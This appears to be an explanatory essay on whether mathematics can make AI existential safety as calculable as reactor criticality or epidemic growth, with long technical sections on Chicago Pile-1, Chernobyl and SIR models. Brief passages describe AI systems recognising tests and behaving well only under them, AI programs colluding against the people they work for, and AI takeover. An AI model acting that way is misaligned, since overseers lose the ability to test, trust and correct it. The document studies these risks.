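# Can mathematics give a principled account of existential safety for AI?

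## What is being asked of mathematics?

Existential safety means keeping a technology from posing an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of an equally irreversible loss of humanity's future. The term is used mostly in research on artificial intelligence (AI), where many researchers expect systems more capable than people and some fear that people will lose control of them. No one can yet calculate how large that danger is. Nuclear engineers can work out before a reactor starts up whether its chain reaction will run away, and epidemiologists can work out from early cases whether an outbreak will grow. Could mathematicians likewise work out, before anyone builds or releases a new AI technology, whether it endangers humanity's survival?

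### Existential risk and existential safety

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examines how each of twenty-nine directions of technical AI research might help humanity survive. Andrew Critch, who trained as a mathematician, worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger worked at MILA, an AI institute in Montreal. They limited the paper to human extinction because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters.

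Their usage is narrower than the common one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to introduce the term "existential risk", meant anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth, which includes a totalitarian regime that never ends. Critch said in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, that he leaves such cases out because people argue endlessly about what is as bad as extinction, but much less about whether humans still exist. Philosophers have not settled how to define the wider sense. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses whether to define a catastrophe by how things turn out or by the prospects beforehand, and whether the loss that counts is one of expected value or of potential. The narrow sense is clearly easier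 to put into mathematics, but on its own it would classify permanent tyranny as safe.

"AI safety" covers far more than existential safety, mostly smaller-scale problems such as keeping a self-driving car from crashing. Critch complained that people worried about extinction had used the term as a euphemism for existential safety for so long that he had heard several of them deny that a self-driving car's navigation was AI safety.

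Car safety and existential safety share a form. A safe car stays within a region of possible states, on the road and not overheating. Existential safety means that the whole world stays within the region of states in which humans exist. But a crash happens at one place and time, and usually somebody is responsible for preventing it. Critch thinks extinction would most likely come from many systems interacting, each doing roughly what its owner wants, much as drivers pollute the air though none of them wants it polluted. A theorem about a single obedient machine would not address that danger. Critch and Krueger also warn that techniques that work on today's systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security.

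### Definitions, measurements and solution concepts

A principled account of safety needs exact definitions of the relevant quantities and conditions, and ways to measure them. It also needs what game theory calls a solution concept, a precise statement of which states or outcomes count as solving the problem. Reactor engineers and epidemiologists have all three.

| | Nuclear reactor | Epidemic |
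|---|---|---|
| Definition | The multiplication factor, k: the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the generation before | The reproduction number, R: the average number of people whom one infected person infects |
| Measurement | Neutron counts from detectors | Counts of new cases, and the usual time from one infection to the next |
| Solution concept | k at 1 while the reactor runs steadily, and below 1 once it shuts down | R below 1, so that the outbreak shrinks |

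The difficulty for AI starts with the definitions. Critch and Krueger define "prepotent" AI as technology whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and which no group of people could then stop or reverse, even if they all agreed to. If the change also makes human survival impossible, they call the technology unsurvivable. They left open what it means for a system to "bring about" such conditions. Suppose one system builds another, and the second makes the planet uninhabitable. Whether the first system brought that about depends on the definition, and until someone settles it, a claim that a system is safe has no clear meaning.

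An accurate measurement cannot make up for a missing definition. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a content recommendation system whose makers intend it to benefit its users. They leave "benefit" undefined and count the minutes people spend on the platform. Even if the count is accurate, content that leaves people angry, misinformed or addicted scores well because it holds their attention.

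### Estimates, bounds and proofs

An estimate is a best guess at a number, and the true value may be higher or lower. Critch and Krueger estimate the chance of natural extinction using a rule of Laplace's, under which an event that has happened s times in n trials has a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of happening in the next trial. Natural causes have not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, so s is 0, n is 100, and the chance for the next century is 1/102, or about 1%. They call this estimate naive and treat it as an upper bound. The method works only because nature has changed little in that time, and we have no comparably long record of advanced AI.

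Estimates of the danger from AI rest on judgment and differ widely. Professional forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1%, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian account of a New York Times story. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The two figures are for different events, since a takeover need not kill everyone, and only Christiano's is conditional on how people build AI.

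An upper bound is a number that the true value cannot exceed, provided certain assumptions hold. It is stronger than an estimate because it can only err by being too high. In August 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed calculating an upper bound on the probability of harm for each action an AI is about to take, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. Harm here means violating a safety specification, a formal statement of outcomes that the system must never bring about. Several theories may fit the past data, and nobody knows which is true. The guardrail therefore searches the plausible theories for a cautious one, uses the probability of harm under that theory as its bound, and blocks the action if the bound is too high. A bound of 100% is always correct but useless, and Bengio lists excessive caution among the open problems.

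A proof leads from stated assumptions to a conclusion with no gaps, but the conclusion is certain only as far as the assumptions are true of the world. A mathematician can therefore prove that a bound holds without proving that a system is safe. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which supplies the mathematics for the guardrail, proves a bound in this sense. A forum post about the paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent*, describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" and contrasts that with a formal proof of safety.

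Any such number also needs a unit, because a probability applies to an event or a period, while a rate per year measures how quickly the chance accumulates. A steady risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century, and a steady 1% a year to about 63%. Risk also accumulates across actions. If a system takes a billion actions, a limit of one in a million on the chance that each causes harm still allows a thousand harmful actions on average.

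### The case for a theory

Most technologies became safe because engineers studied accidents and changed the designs. That method cannot prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Critch makes the related point that human extinction has never happened, or nobody would be here to discuss it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw part of the problem in 1960. In a passage that Critch and Krueger quote, he wrote that if people use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable for them to intervene, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

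Testing AI systems in advance is the obvious alternative to learning from accidents, and Bengio thinks the law should require it. He argues, however, that developers who find bad behavior in a test know they must act, but those who find none may still have a dangerous system. Conditions in use may differ from those in the test, or the system may have recognized the test and behaved well because of it.

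A theory can extend knowledge to cases that nobody has tried. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro notes that mechanical engineers get the figures in their handbooks, such as the load at which a ball bearing fails, partly from fundamental physics and partly from experiment. The more physics they understand, the fewer experiments they need. Without any physics they can still get statistical guarantees from experiments, but only if they use the results under the same conditions as the tests. A new and more powerful kind of AI would not meet that requirement. This seems to me the best argument that a theory would be valuable, though it is no evidence that one exists.

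The British government's research agency ARIA acted on the same reasoning when it made "Mathematics for Safe AI" one of its original funding areas. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) suggested that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs might let people have the benefits of powerful AI without the harm. ARIA moved the area into a broader one about trust in August 2026.

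### Levine's invitation

Levine's paper, finished in September 2026, aims to recruit mathematicians to AI safety. It covers logic, probability, algebra and analysis, and each part ends with open problems for people new to the field. He worries less about a sudden disaster than about people gradually losing power. Competition pushes people to hand decisions to technology they do not understand, and companies, states and armies made up mostly of AI agents may stop taking human values into account.

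Levine asks for AI with three properties. It is *legible* to the extent that researchers can understand how it represents concepts internally. It is *steerable* to the extent that developers and users can predictably change its behavior with simple interventions while it runs. It is *cooperative* to the extent that its dealings with people and other AIs produce broadly good outcomes for humanity. Levine deliberately chose dry terms, and he thinks mathematicians could, with great effort, define and measure all three properties.

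One theorem he recounts gives an idea of what success looks like. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The theorem concerns players that are programs able to read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if the formal system proves that a sentence is true if it is provable, then the system proves the sentence itself. The system can prove that if "both FairBots cooperate" is provable, both programs will find a proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore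 provable, so the two programs cooperate.

That definition has a result attached, but it is still far from addressing survival. The original FairBot may search for a proof forever. Critch supplied a version that stops, but how long it must search is one of Levine's open problems. Levine also points out that programs this transparent to each other could collude against the people they work for. Of his three properties, only cooperativeness comes close to existential safety, because it refers to "broadly good outcomes for humanity", which is the hardest part to define.

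### People and money

The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a six-week program in late 2025, began from the observation that many mathematicians wanted to contribute to AI safety. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, received the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, and announced that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI. He told Quanta Magazine (*Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, 2026) that he wants proofs that complex systems of AI agents will not act in unintended ways, because stakes this high call for "a very high level of assurance". Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reports his criticism of current practice, in which developers ask the model to be good, check whether it is, and more or less leave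 it there if it behaves for long enough. He would prefer controlled procedures in which a model cannot carry out certain operations until other conditions hold, but admits that this is much easier to say than to do.

By September his plans had changed. He and Critch founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), a nonprofit that will work with OpenAI and other laboratories. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, writes that Tsimerman had taken leave from Toronto to work at OpenAI, whereas Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, presents him as founding the institute instead. The institute aims to quantify the risks of AI and plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for semester-long visits, starting in January 2027. Its first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, a US philanthropic funder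 formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute will skip academic peer review to publish faster.

Resolution, another new nonprofit, is much larger. Its founders come from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to AI. They plan a staff of 40 to 80 within two years. Their only funder so far is Coefficient Giving, with a grant of $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. They want grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Ideally, they write, there would first be a proof that it was safe, but they expect to settle for much less. They do hope to prove an "asymptotic guarantee", meaning that a training method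 brings the chance of unsafe behavior down to a tolerable level given enough training time, data and the like. Theorists have such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms but none for neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. Resolution will make assumptions about the training process instead of trying to prove guarantees for neural networks, and then try to bring practice as close to those assumptions as it can.

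The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, or RESI, models its approach on cryptography. Some of its founders are cryptographers, with experience of turning a vague idea into an exact definition and then building something that meets it. They want to specify safety properties and analyze the guarantees before deployment, on the grounds that testing can find failures but cannot establish that whole classes of failure are absent. They would also count a proof that some goal is impossible as progress, since it would show that the problem needs restating. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano leads, is older and much smaller. According to Antena 3, it has eight employees, who are looking for a mathematical way to know in advance what an AI system will do.

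### Ill-defined or too hard

Not all mathematicians find the invitation convincing. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter judged many of the problems "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable", and another, who described themselves as a working mathematician, agreed. Two comments don't show what mathematicians in general think. The first commenter argued that programs are so varied and complicated that most general questions about them are intractable, and that mathematicians make progress only where they find enough structure. Other problems, in the commenter's view, concern things that do not exist, such as what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Someone has to decide what properties such a thing should have before mathematicians can prove anything about it, and that decision is as much a task for philosophers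 as for mathematicians.

Another participant recalled that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early center of this work, said between about 2012 and 2014 that making AI safe was more a problem of mathematics than of programming, and that it later mostly gave up on solving its technical agenda in time. Resolution's founders concede much of this. They know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so they are funding many at once, and they say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. The skeptical commenter thought progress was possible, but only if someone stated the problems in a form that mathematicians can solve and that is still relevant to AI.

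## How does reactor theory tell engineers when a chain reaction is safe?

A nuclear reactor gets its energy from fission. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing energy and, on average, about 2.4 new neutrons. Some of these escape from the reactor, some are absorbed by other materials, and the rest split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to split another nucleus. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a training text for reactor staff, calculates k as the product of six factors. Four depend on the materials, including the chance that a neutron slows down without being captured by uranium-238. The other two are the chances that a neutron does not leak out while it is slowing down and after it has slowed. A large reactor loses a smaller share of its neutrons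 than a small one, so the same materials can have k below 1 in a small reactor and above 1 in a large one.

### From k to a rate of growth

Suppose a reactor contains n neutrons. One generation later it contains kn, a gain of (k − 1)n. If a generation lasts l seconds (the neutron lifetime), the gain per second is (k − 1)n/l. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so a population that starts at n₀ becomes, after t seconds,

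n(t) = n₀ e^((k − 1)t/l)

The reactor period is the time the neutron population takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. It equals l/(k − 1), where l is the average neutron lifetime and k is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation. The population doubles in about 0.69 of a period.

When k is below 1, the reactor is subcritical and any chain reaction dies out. When k is exactly 1, the reactor is critical and the neutron population holds steady, which is the normal condition of a working power station. When k is above 1, the reactor is supercritical and the population grows.

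A subcritical heap of uranium still contains some neutrons, because its nuclei occasionally split by themselves. Suppose S new neutrons appear this way in each generation, and each neutron produces k neutrons in the next generation on average. Each generation then contains S new neutrons, kS descended from the previous generation's new neutrons, k²S from the generation before that, and so on. The total is S/(1 − k), which is 10S when k is 0.9 and 100S when k is 0.99. An experimenter can therefore tell from the rising neutron count that k is approaching 1 while the heap is still subcritical.

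Above the threshold, growth can be extremely fast. In an example from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) training material, k is 1.012 and the neutron lifetime is 60 millionths of a second. The period is 0.005 seconds, so the neutron population grows almost 500 million-fold within a tenth of a second. Nobody could run a reactor if all neutrons behaved like this.

### Delayed neutrons

Most neutrons are prompt, emerging at the moment of fission. In uranium-235 about 0.65% are delayed, emerging when certain fragments of the split nuclei decay, with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds. *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary*, in the Energy Department's handbook, gives an average generation time of about 12.5 seconds for delayed neutrons and 0.00005 seconds for prompt ones. The average over all neutrons is then 0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5, or about 0.08 seconds, which is some 1,600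 times longer than the average for prompt neutrons alone.

In a reactor with k at 1.0006, prompt neutrons cannot sustain a chain reaction on their own. Counting only prompt neutrons, each generation is 1.0006 × 0.9935 = 0.9941 times the size of the last, so a family of prompt neutrons dies out after about 170 members on average. Those 170 leave behind enough unstable fragments to release about 1.1 delayed neutrons, each of which starts a new family. The population therefore grows by about a tenth every 12.5 seconds, slowly enough for a person to watch a dial and move a control rod made of neutron-absorbing material.

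This protection ends when k reaches about 1.0065. At this point, called prompt criticality, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain reaction, and the delayed ones no longer limit how fast it grows. At k = 1.01, with the short prompt lifetime above, the population doubles in about a hundredth of a second. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Stable Period Equation* (1993), the period changes smoothly on either side of prompt criticality, which is only a convenient marker for the shift from one time scale to the other. Operators therefore need a wide margin. nuceng.ca's *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004) rules out even approaching prompt criticality.

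### Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in late 1942, under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium. They stacked graphite bricks around lumps of uranium and uranium oxide, because graphite slows neutrons and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. No one had yet sustained a chain reaction, so the team had to learn about k from piles in which it was below 1. They built thirty of these before the final pile, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982).

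Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, includes his colleagues' account of the method. They put a neutron source at the base of a square column of graphite and uranium and measured the neutron intensity at several heights. The intensity fell with height because neutrons leaked out of the sides, but fission replaced some of them, so a slower fall meant a higher k. For a column of width a, in which the intensity falls by a factor of e over a height b,

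k = 1 + L²(2π²/a² − 1/b²)

where L measures how far neutrons travel before something absorbs them. In one column a was 256.9 cm, b was 62.74 cm and L² was 712 cm², which gives k = 1.032. This is the value for an endless lattice of the same materials, with no leakage. Purer graphite raised it to 1.039, and uranium metal in place of oxide to about 1.07.

As the real pile went up, the team left a piece of indium foil near its center each night and measured in the morning how radioactive the neutrons had made it. If the lattice had a k of exactly 1 before leakage, this activity, A, would grow as the square of the pile's effective radius, R, and R²/A would stay constant. Instead, R²/A fell from 390 at layer 15 to 70 at layer 45, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. Fermi extended the curve and found that it would reach zero at about layer 56. At that point A would in theory become infinite, which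 meant that k for the whole pile would be 1. The team stopped at layer 57. With all the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips removed, k was about 1.0006.

On December 2, Fermi's team pulled the last control rod out in steps. After each step the intensity rose and then leveled off, and Fermi had predicted each level. In the middle of the afternoon he asked for the rod to come out another foot and told a colleague that this time the intensity would keep rising, and it did. The team ended the run with the safety rods when the power reached about half a watt.

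The theory also predicts how fast the pile should have responded. The handbook's page on *Reactor Period* adds a prompt term to a delayed term. For a constant k only slightly above 1, the sum is approximately

T = l/(k − 1) + (β − (k − 1))/(λ(k − 1))

where β is the delayed fraction, 0.0065, and λ is the rate at which the fragments decay, about 0.08 per second. With a neutron lifetime of 0.001 seconds, the first term is 1.7 seconds and the second 123 seconds, so the period is about two minutes. Fermi reported a "relaxation time" of about two minutes with the cadmium out. Without delayed neutrons only the first term would remain. The power would have doubled in about 1.2 seconds and, if nothing had intervened, grown more than a million billion-fold in a minute.

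Popular accounts, such as *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger from AI, often have the power doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold. Both the rate and the duration are doubtful. Fermi wrote that the intensity doubled roughly every minute, which fits a two-minute period (the time to grow by a factor of e) better than a two-minute doubling time. The two measures may have been confused early on, since Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, explained "relaxation time" as the time to double. The Energy Department's history has the run lasting from 3:25 to 3:53, but a footnote gives 3:36 as the accepted start, which leaves 17 minutes. With a two-minute period, the power would rise about 5,000-fold in 17 minutes and over a million-fold in 28. Small errors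 in the growth rate or duration therefore produce large errors in the total rise, but they don't affect whether k was above 1.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* also argues that understanding averted a disaster that rules and paperwork would not have prevented. That is mostly fair, but Fermi's understanding had gaps. He concluded that the small experiments had underestimated k by about 0.003 or 0.004, roughly half the distance from criticality to prompt criticality. The pile went critical before the team had finished the sphere they had planned. This did no harm because they were measuring as they built and had put cadmium strips in well before the critical layer. At the start-up, one man stood ready with an axe to cut the rope holding back an emergency rod, and three more waited above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution. The team knew from the theory what to measure and which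 precautions would work, but they still needed the measurements and the precautions.

### Feedback

At half a watt the pile hardly warmed up, so k stayed at the value the rods set. In a power reactor the chain reaction heats the fuel and boils the water or makes it less dense, and these changes alter k. Engineers describe the effect on k using reactivity, (k − 1)/k, which is zero at criticality. A reactivity coefficient is the change in reactivity per unit change in another quantity, such as temperature, power or the share of steam in the cooling water.

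Suppose an operator withdraws a control rod from a critical reactor, adding a small reactivity r. If each extra megawatt changes reactivity by an amount c, then after a rise of P megawatts the reactivity is r + cP. If c is negative, reactivity returns to zero when P reaches r/|c|, and the reactor settles at a higher power. If c is positive, each rise in power adds reactivity, so power grows faster than exponentially until something absorbs the neutrons or the reactor breaks apart.

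Uranium-238 provides one of the most useful negative coefficients. It captures more neutrons when hot, and because it is in the fuel itself, the effect is almost immediate. Operators of TRIGA research reactors, which have specially designed fuel, deliberately take them past prompt criticality, the IAEA notes. The power shoots up, the fuel heats, and k drops back within a fraction of a second. Whether a reactor survives therefore depends on its coefficients as well as on k, but *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* leaves out this feedback when it describes a reactor as exploding once k goes 0.65% past criticality.

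### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons and ordinary water carries away the heat. In most water-cooled reactors the water also slows the neutrons, so k falls when the water turns to steam. In an RBMK the graphite keeps slowing neutrons without the water, and the main effect of steam is to leave less water to absorb them. More steam could therefore raise k. *Reactivity calculations of the Chernobyl accident* concludes that a light-water reactor with less than the ideal amount of moderator (the material that slows neutrons) cannot go through the same sequence.

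The designers' documents listed the steam coefficient as negative. Analysts later calculated that, with the usual mix of fresh and used fuel in a running RBMK, losing all the water would raise k by four to five times the delayed neutron fraction, far beyond prompt criticality. These figures come from *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), in which the agency's safety advisers revised their 1986 report. In normal operation, other effects outweighed that of the steam, so a rise in power still lowered k. But at low power, with few control rods in the core, a rise in power could raise k.

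The operators got into that state while preparing a test of a turbine generator. They had planned to run the reactor at 700 megawatts of heat, but the power collapsed to 30 and they could bring it back only to 200. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up, and they withdrew nearly all the control rods to compensate. They knew that the equivalent of at least 15 rods was supposed to stay in the core, but they thought the purpose was to keep the power evenly distributed. They did not know that withdrawing rods also made the steam coefficient more strongly positive. Nuclear Engineering International puts the equivalent number of rods in the core at eight shortly before the explosion, and the plant's computer needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

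When the test began, the pumps running off the turbine slowed down, so less water flowed and more of it boiled. The emergency shutdown that followed probably made things worse. Each control rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part. As a fully withdrawn rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and raised k there. The IAEA's advisers could not be certain what set off the power surge, but they thought the rods were probably decisive. Engineers had noticed the effect in 1983 at another RBMK reactor, at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes but made none, apparently because people thought the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

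The advisers at first mainly blamed the operators for breaking rules. By 1992 they had learned that some of those rules had not existed, including a supposed ban on running for long below 700 megawatts, though they still judged the operators' conduct harshly. They wrote that no procedure covered the state the reactor had reached, and no independent body had examined it. Neutron growth followed the same laws at Chernobyl as in Chicago, but the operators did not know how k would respond to steam and to the rods in the state they had created, so the equation was no use to them. The equation also leaves out the chance of a pump failing or a person making a mistake, which engineers have to estimate separately.

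### What made the theory possible

Reactor theory needs very little information about a reactor's state. The simplest version tracks only the number of neutrons, and a single number, k, determines whether it grows. Accounting for delayed neutrons also requires tracking the number of fission fragments that have yet to decay. This description can be too simple for a large core. The Chernobyl core was 7 meters high and nearly 12 across, so large that just before the accident the chain reactions in its upper and lower halves were running almost independently. Engineers could not have told from one value of k for the whole core that the control rods were about to make the lower half supercritical.

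Physicists could also safely measure neutron lifetimes, delayed fractions and the k of a lattice, using experiments too small to run away. They did not have to find the delayed fraction by letting reactivity exceed it, which would have caused an accident.

Engineers can learn about large reactors from small experiments only if the same laws hold in both. They do, because neutrons are so sparse that they almost never meet one another. Each neutron's behavior depends on the material around it and hardly at all on how many others there are. A bigger pile leaks a smaller fraction of its neutrons, by an amount physicists can calculate, and a hotter one has different coefficients, which they can measure. Fermi could therefore draw a line through his readings and trust it to predict the effect of layers not yet added.

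Finally, a pile behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, except that a foil or counter absorbs a few neutrons, which the experimenter can correct for. A reading taken at night was therefore still valid in the morning. Developers testing an AI system cannot assume this, because the system may recognize the test and behave differently. Whether AI that helps to improve AI has any counterpart to k is a separate question.

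This explains why physicists could predict a chain reaction, but they could control one only because uranium fission happens to release some neutrons after a delay. Without these delayed neutrons, Fermi could have calculated the critical layer just as accurately, but the reaction would have doubled about every second, leaving him little time to act.

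## How does epidemic theory tell when an outbreak will grow?

An infectious disease also spreads by a chain reaction, but each new case leaves one fewer person to infect. In *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick (1927) showed that an epidemic can end while some people can still catch the disease and the germ has not weakened. The usual explanations at the time were that nobody was left to infect or that the germ had grown weaker.

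### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

The simplest version of their model divides a population into three shares: s is susceptible, i is infected, and z is "removed", meaning recovered and immune, or dead. It assumes that everyone is equally susceptible, that people mix evenly, and that one infection gives full immunity. An infected person surrounded by susceptible people infects b of them a day, and infected people recover or die at a rate g, so the average infection lasts 1/g days. Then

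ds/dt = −bsi

di/dt = bsi − gi

dz/dt = gi

New infections depend on s times i because each one takes a susceptible person and an infected one.

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the reproduction number when nobody is immune. Here it equals b/g, the daily infections per case multiplied by the length of the illness. If b is 0.6 and the illness lasts five days, R0 is 3. Written with R0, the second equation is di/dt = g(R0s − 1)i. At the start s is almost 1, so infections grow as e^((R0 − 1)gt). The same equation describes neutrons in a reactor, with k in place of R0 and the neutron lifetime in place of the length of the illness.

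As people become immune, the reproduction number falls to R = R0s, where s is the share of people still susceptible. Infections rise while R is above 1 and decline once it is below 1. Growth stops when s falls to 1/R0, which means that a share 1 − 1/R0 of people are immune. For R0 = 3, that share is two-thirds.

An unchecked epidemic goes well past that point. At its peak, with R0 = 3, 30% of the population is infected at once, and these people go on infecting others, though fewer than one each on average. Dividing the first equation by the third gives ds/dz = −R0s, and therefore s = e^(−R0z) if everyone was susceptible at the start. When the epidemic is over nobody is infected, so s = 1 − z, and

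1 − z = e^(−R0z)

For R0 = 3 the solution is z = 0.94, so an unchecked epidemic would infect 94% of people, whereas making 67% immune beforehand would prevent it. The share infected rises steeply just above the threshold, from zero at R0 = 1 to 18% at 1.1 and 58% at 1.5.

Kermack and McKendrick described a threshold population density below which no epidemic can occur. They did not use R0, which is the actual density divided by that threshold. They also proved that the final-size equation still holds when infectiousness varies during an illness, so the total number infected depends on R0 and hardly at all on when during the illness people are infectious.

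Kermack and McKendrick fitted a curve to the weekly deaths from plague in Bombay between December 1905 and July 1906, and it roughly followed their rise and fall. But fleas carried the plague from rats to people, and the two listed five assumptions about the rats, none of which strictly held. They warned readers not to deduce the actual rates from the fit. A formula with three adjustable numbers can match many single-peaked curves, so the fit is weak evidence that the model was right.

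### When luck ends an outbreak

The equations treat infections as a smooth flow, which works for thousands of cases but not for three. Both early epidemics and fission chains are branching processes, in which each individual leaves a random number of successors and then drops out. Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied such processes in the 19th century to learn why surnames disappear, and David Hawkins and Stanislaw Ulam reinvented the theory for neutrons in 1944, according to *Re-inventing Willis*. In *Space and time correlations for diffusion models*, Bonnet, Mancusi and Zoia (2022) match the two cases term by term, pairing infection with fission, recovery with neutron capture, and the incubation of a disease with the delay of some neutrons. They note that averages are enough when numbers are large, as in a reactor at full power, but that a model of a young outbreak has to include chance.

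Let q be the probability that the chain of infections from one case eventually dies out. If the first person infects n others, all n of their chains must die out too, which has probability qⁿ. Averaging over the possible values of n gives

q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + …

where pₙ is the chance of infecting exactly n people. The answer is the smallest solution that is not negative. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (2012) sets out the general theorem: extinction is certain if the average number of successors is 1 or less (unless everyone has exactly one), and uncertain if it is more. The theorem would apply equally to AI programs that copy themselves, as long as each copy multiplied independently.

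If everyone is equally infectious and the number each person infects varies only by luck, the equation becomes q = e^(−R0(1 − q)). This is the final-size equation with q in place of 1 − z, so for R0 = 3 an outbreak that starts from a single case dies out 6% of the time. Real diseases spread much less evenly. Epidemiologists describe the unevenness with a dispersion parameter, here called d, and a smaller d means that fewer people do most of the infecting. The equation is then q = (1 + R0(1 − q)/d)^(−d). *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith et al., 2005) estimates d at 0.16 for SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread in 2003. The results for R0 = 3 are as follows.

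| Pattern of spreading | People who infect nobody | Chance that a single case dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally infectious | 5% | 6% |
| Constant recovery rate, so that some people stay infectious longer | 25% | 33% |
| As uneven as SARS (d = 0.16) | 62% | 76% |

All three diseases have the same R0 and the same threshold, but a chain of infections started by one case of the third usually dies out. If there are ten separate cases, the chance that all ten chains die out is only about 7%. COVID-19 transmission may have been even more uneven. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* puts d at about 0.1, with roughly 10% of cases causing 80% of infections. But a review cited in *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility* found estimates of that share ranging from 1% to 38% of people.

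The threshold is less clear-cut when conditions fluctuate. Suppose that each week cases either double or fall to 45% of what they were, with equal chances. The average growth rate is slightly negative, yet the average number of cases after a week is 1.225 times what it was, because growth compounds and the number of cases cannot fall below zero. *Noise can lead to exponential epidemic spreading despite R0 below one* (2021) works out this effect for branching processes whose extinction rate varies over time.

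### Lowering R

*Cellular Superspreaders* explains that R0 is roughly the number of susceptible people an infected person meets while infectious, multiplied by the chance of infecting each one. Health authorities can lower either number.

Vaccination reduces the number of susceptible people. If R0 = 3 and a vaccine fully protects 90% of those who receive it, authorities need to vaccinate 74% of the population to bring R down to 1. If the vaccine protects only 60%, R would still be 1.2 after everybody had been vaccinated, so authorities would also need other measures.

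Isolation shortens the time an infected person spends among others, but it usually starts only when symptoms appear. If a third of infections happen before symptoms, even instant and perfect isolation at that point leaves R at a third of R0, which is exactly 1 when R0 = 3. An estimate quoted in *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* put this share between a third and a half for COVID-19. According to the same paper, the share should not be treated as fixed. Suppose each person infects one other before symptoms and two after. If isolation prevents one of the later infections, the early share rises from a third to a half, although the virus has not changed.

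Contact tracing finds infected people before they have symptoms, which shortens the infectious period of those whom isolation alone would reach too late. It worked against smallpox and SARS but not against foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock, according to *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*. Delays and missed contacts make tracing much less effective. In one set of simulations reviewed in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, tracing and isolation stopped outbreaks with R0 above 2.5 when less than 1% of transmission came before symptoms, a far stricter condition than the ideal calculation gives. Imperfect tracing can be enough when R0 is close to 1. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* simulated a bird flu with R0 = 1.1 in which 40% of infections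 caused no symptoms. Tracing 40% of contacts and isolating those who fell ill cut the average outbreak from 41 cases to fewer than 10.

### People react

Unlike neutrons, people change their behavior when they hear an epidemic is growing. They meet fewer others, which lowers b, and go out again when the epidemic recedes. R then tends to stay near 1, and the epidemic comes in waves or stays at a plateau instead of peaking once, as in the 1927 model.

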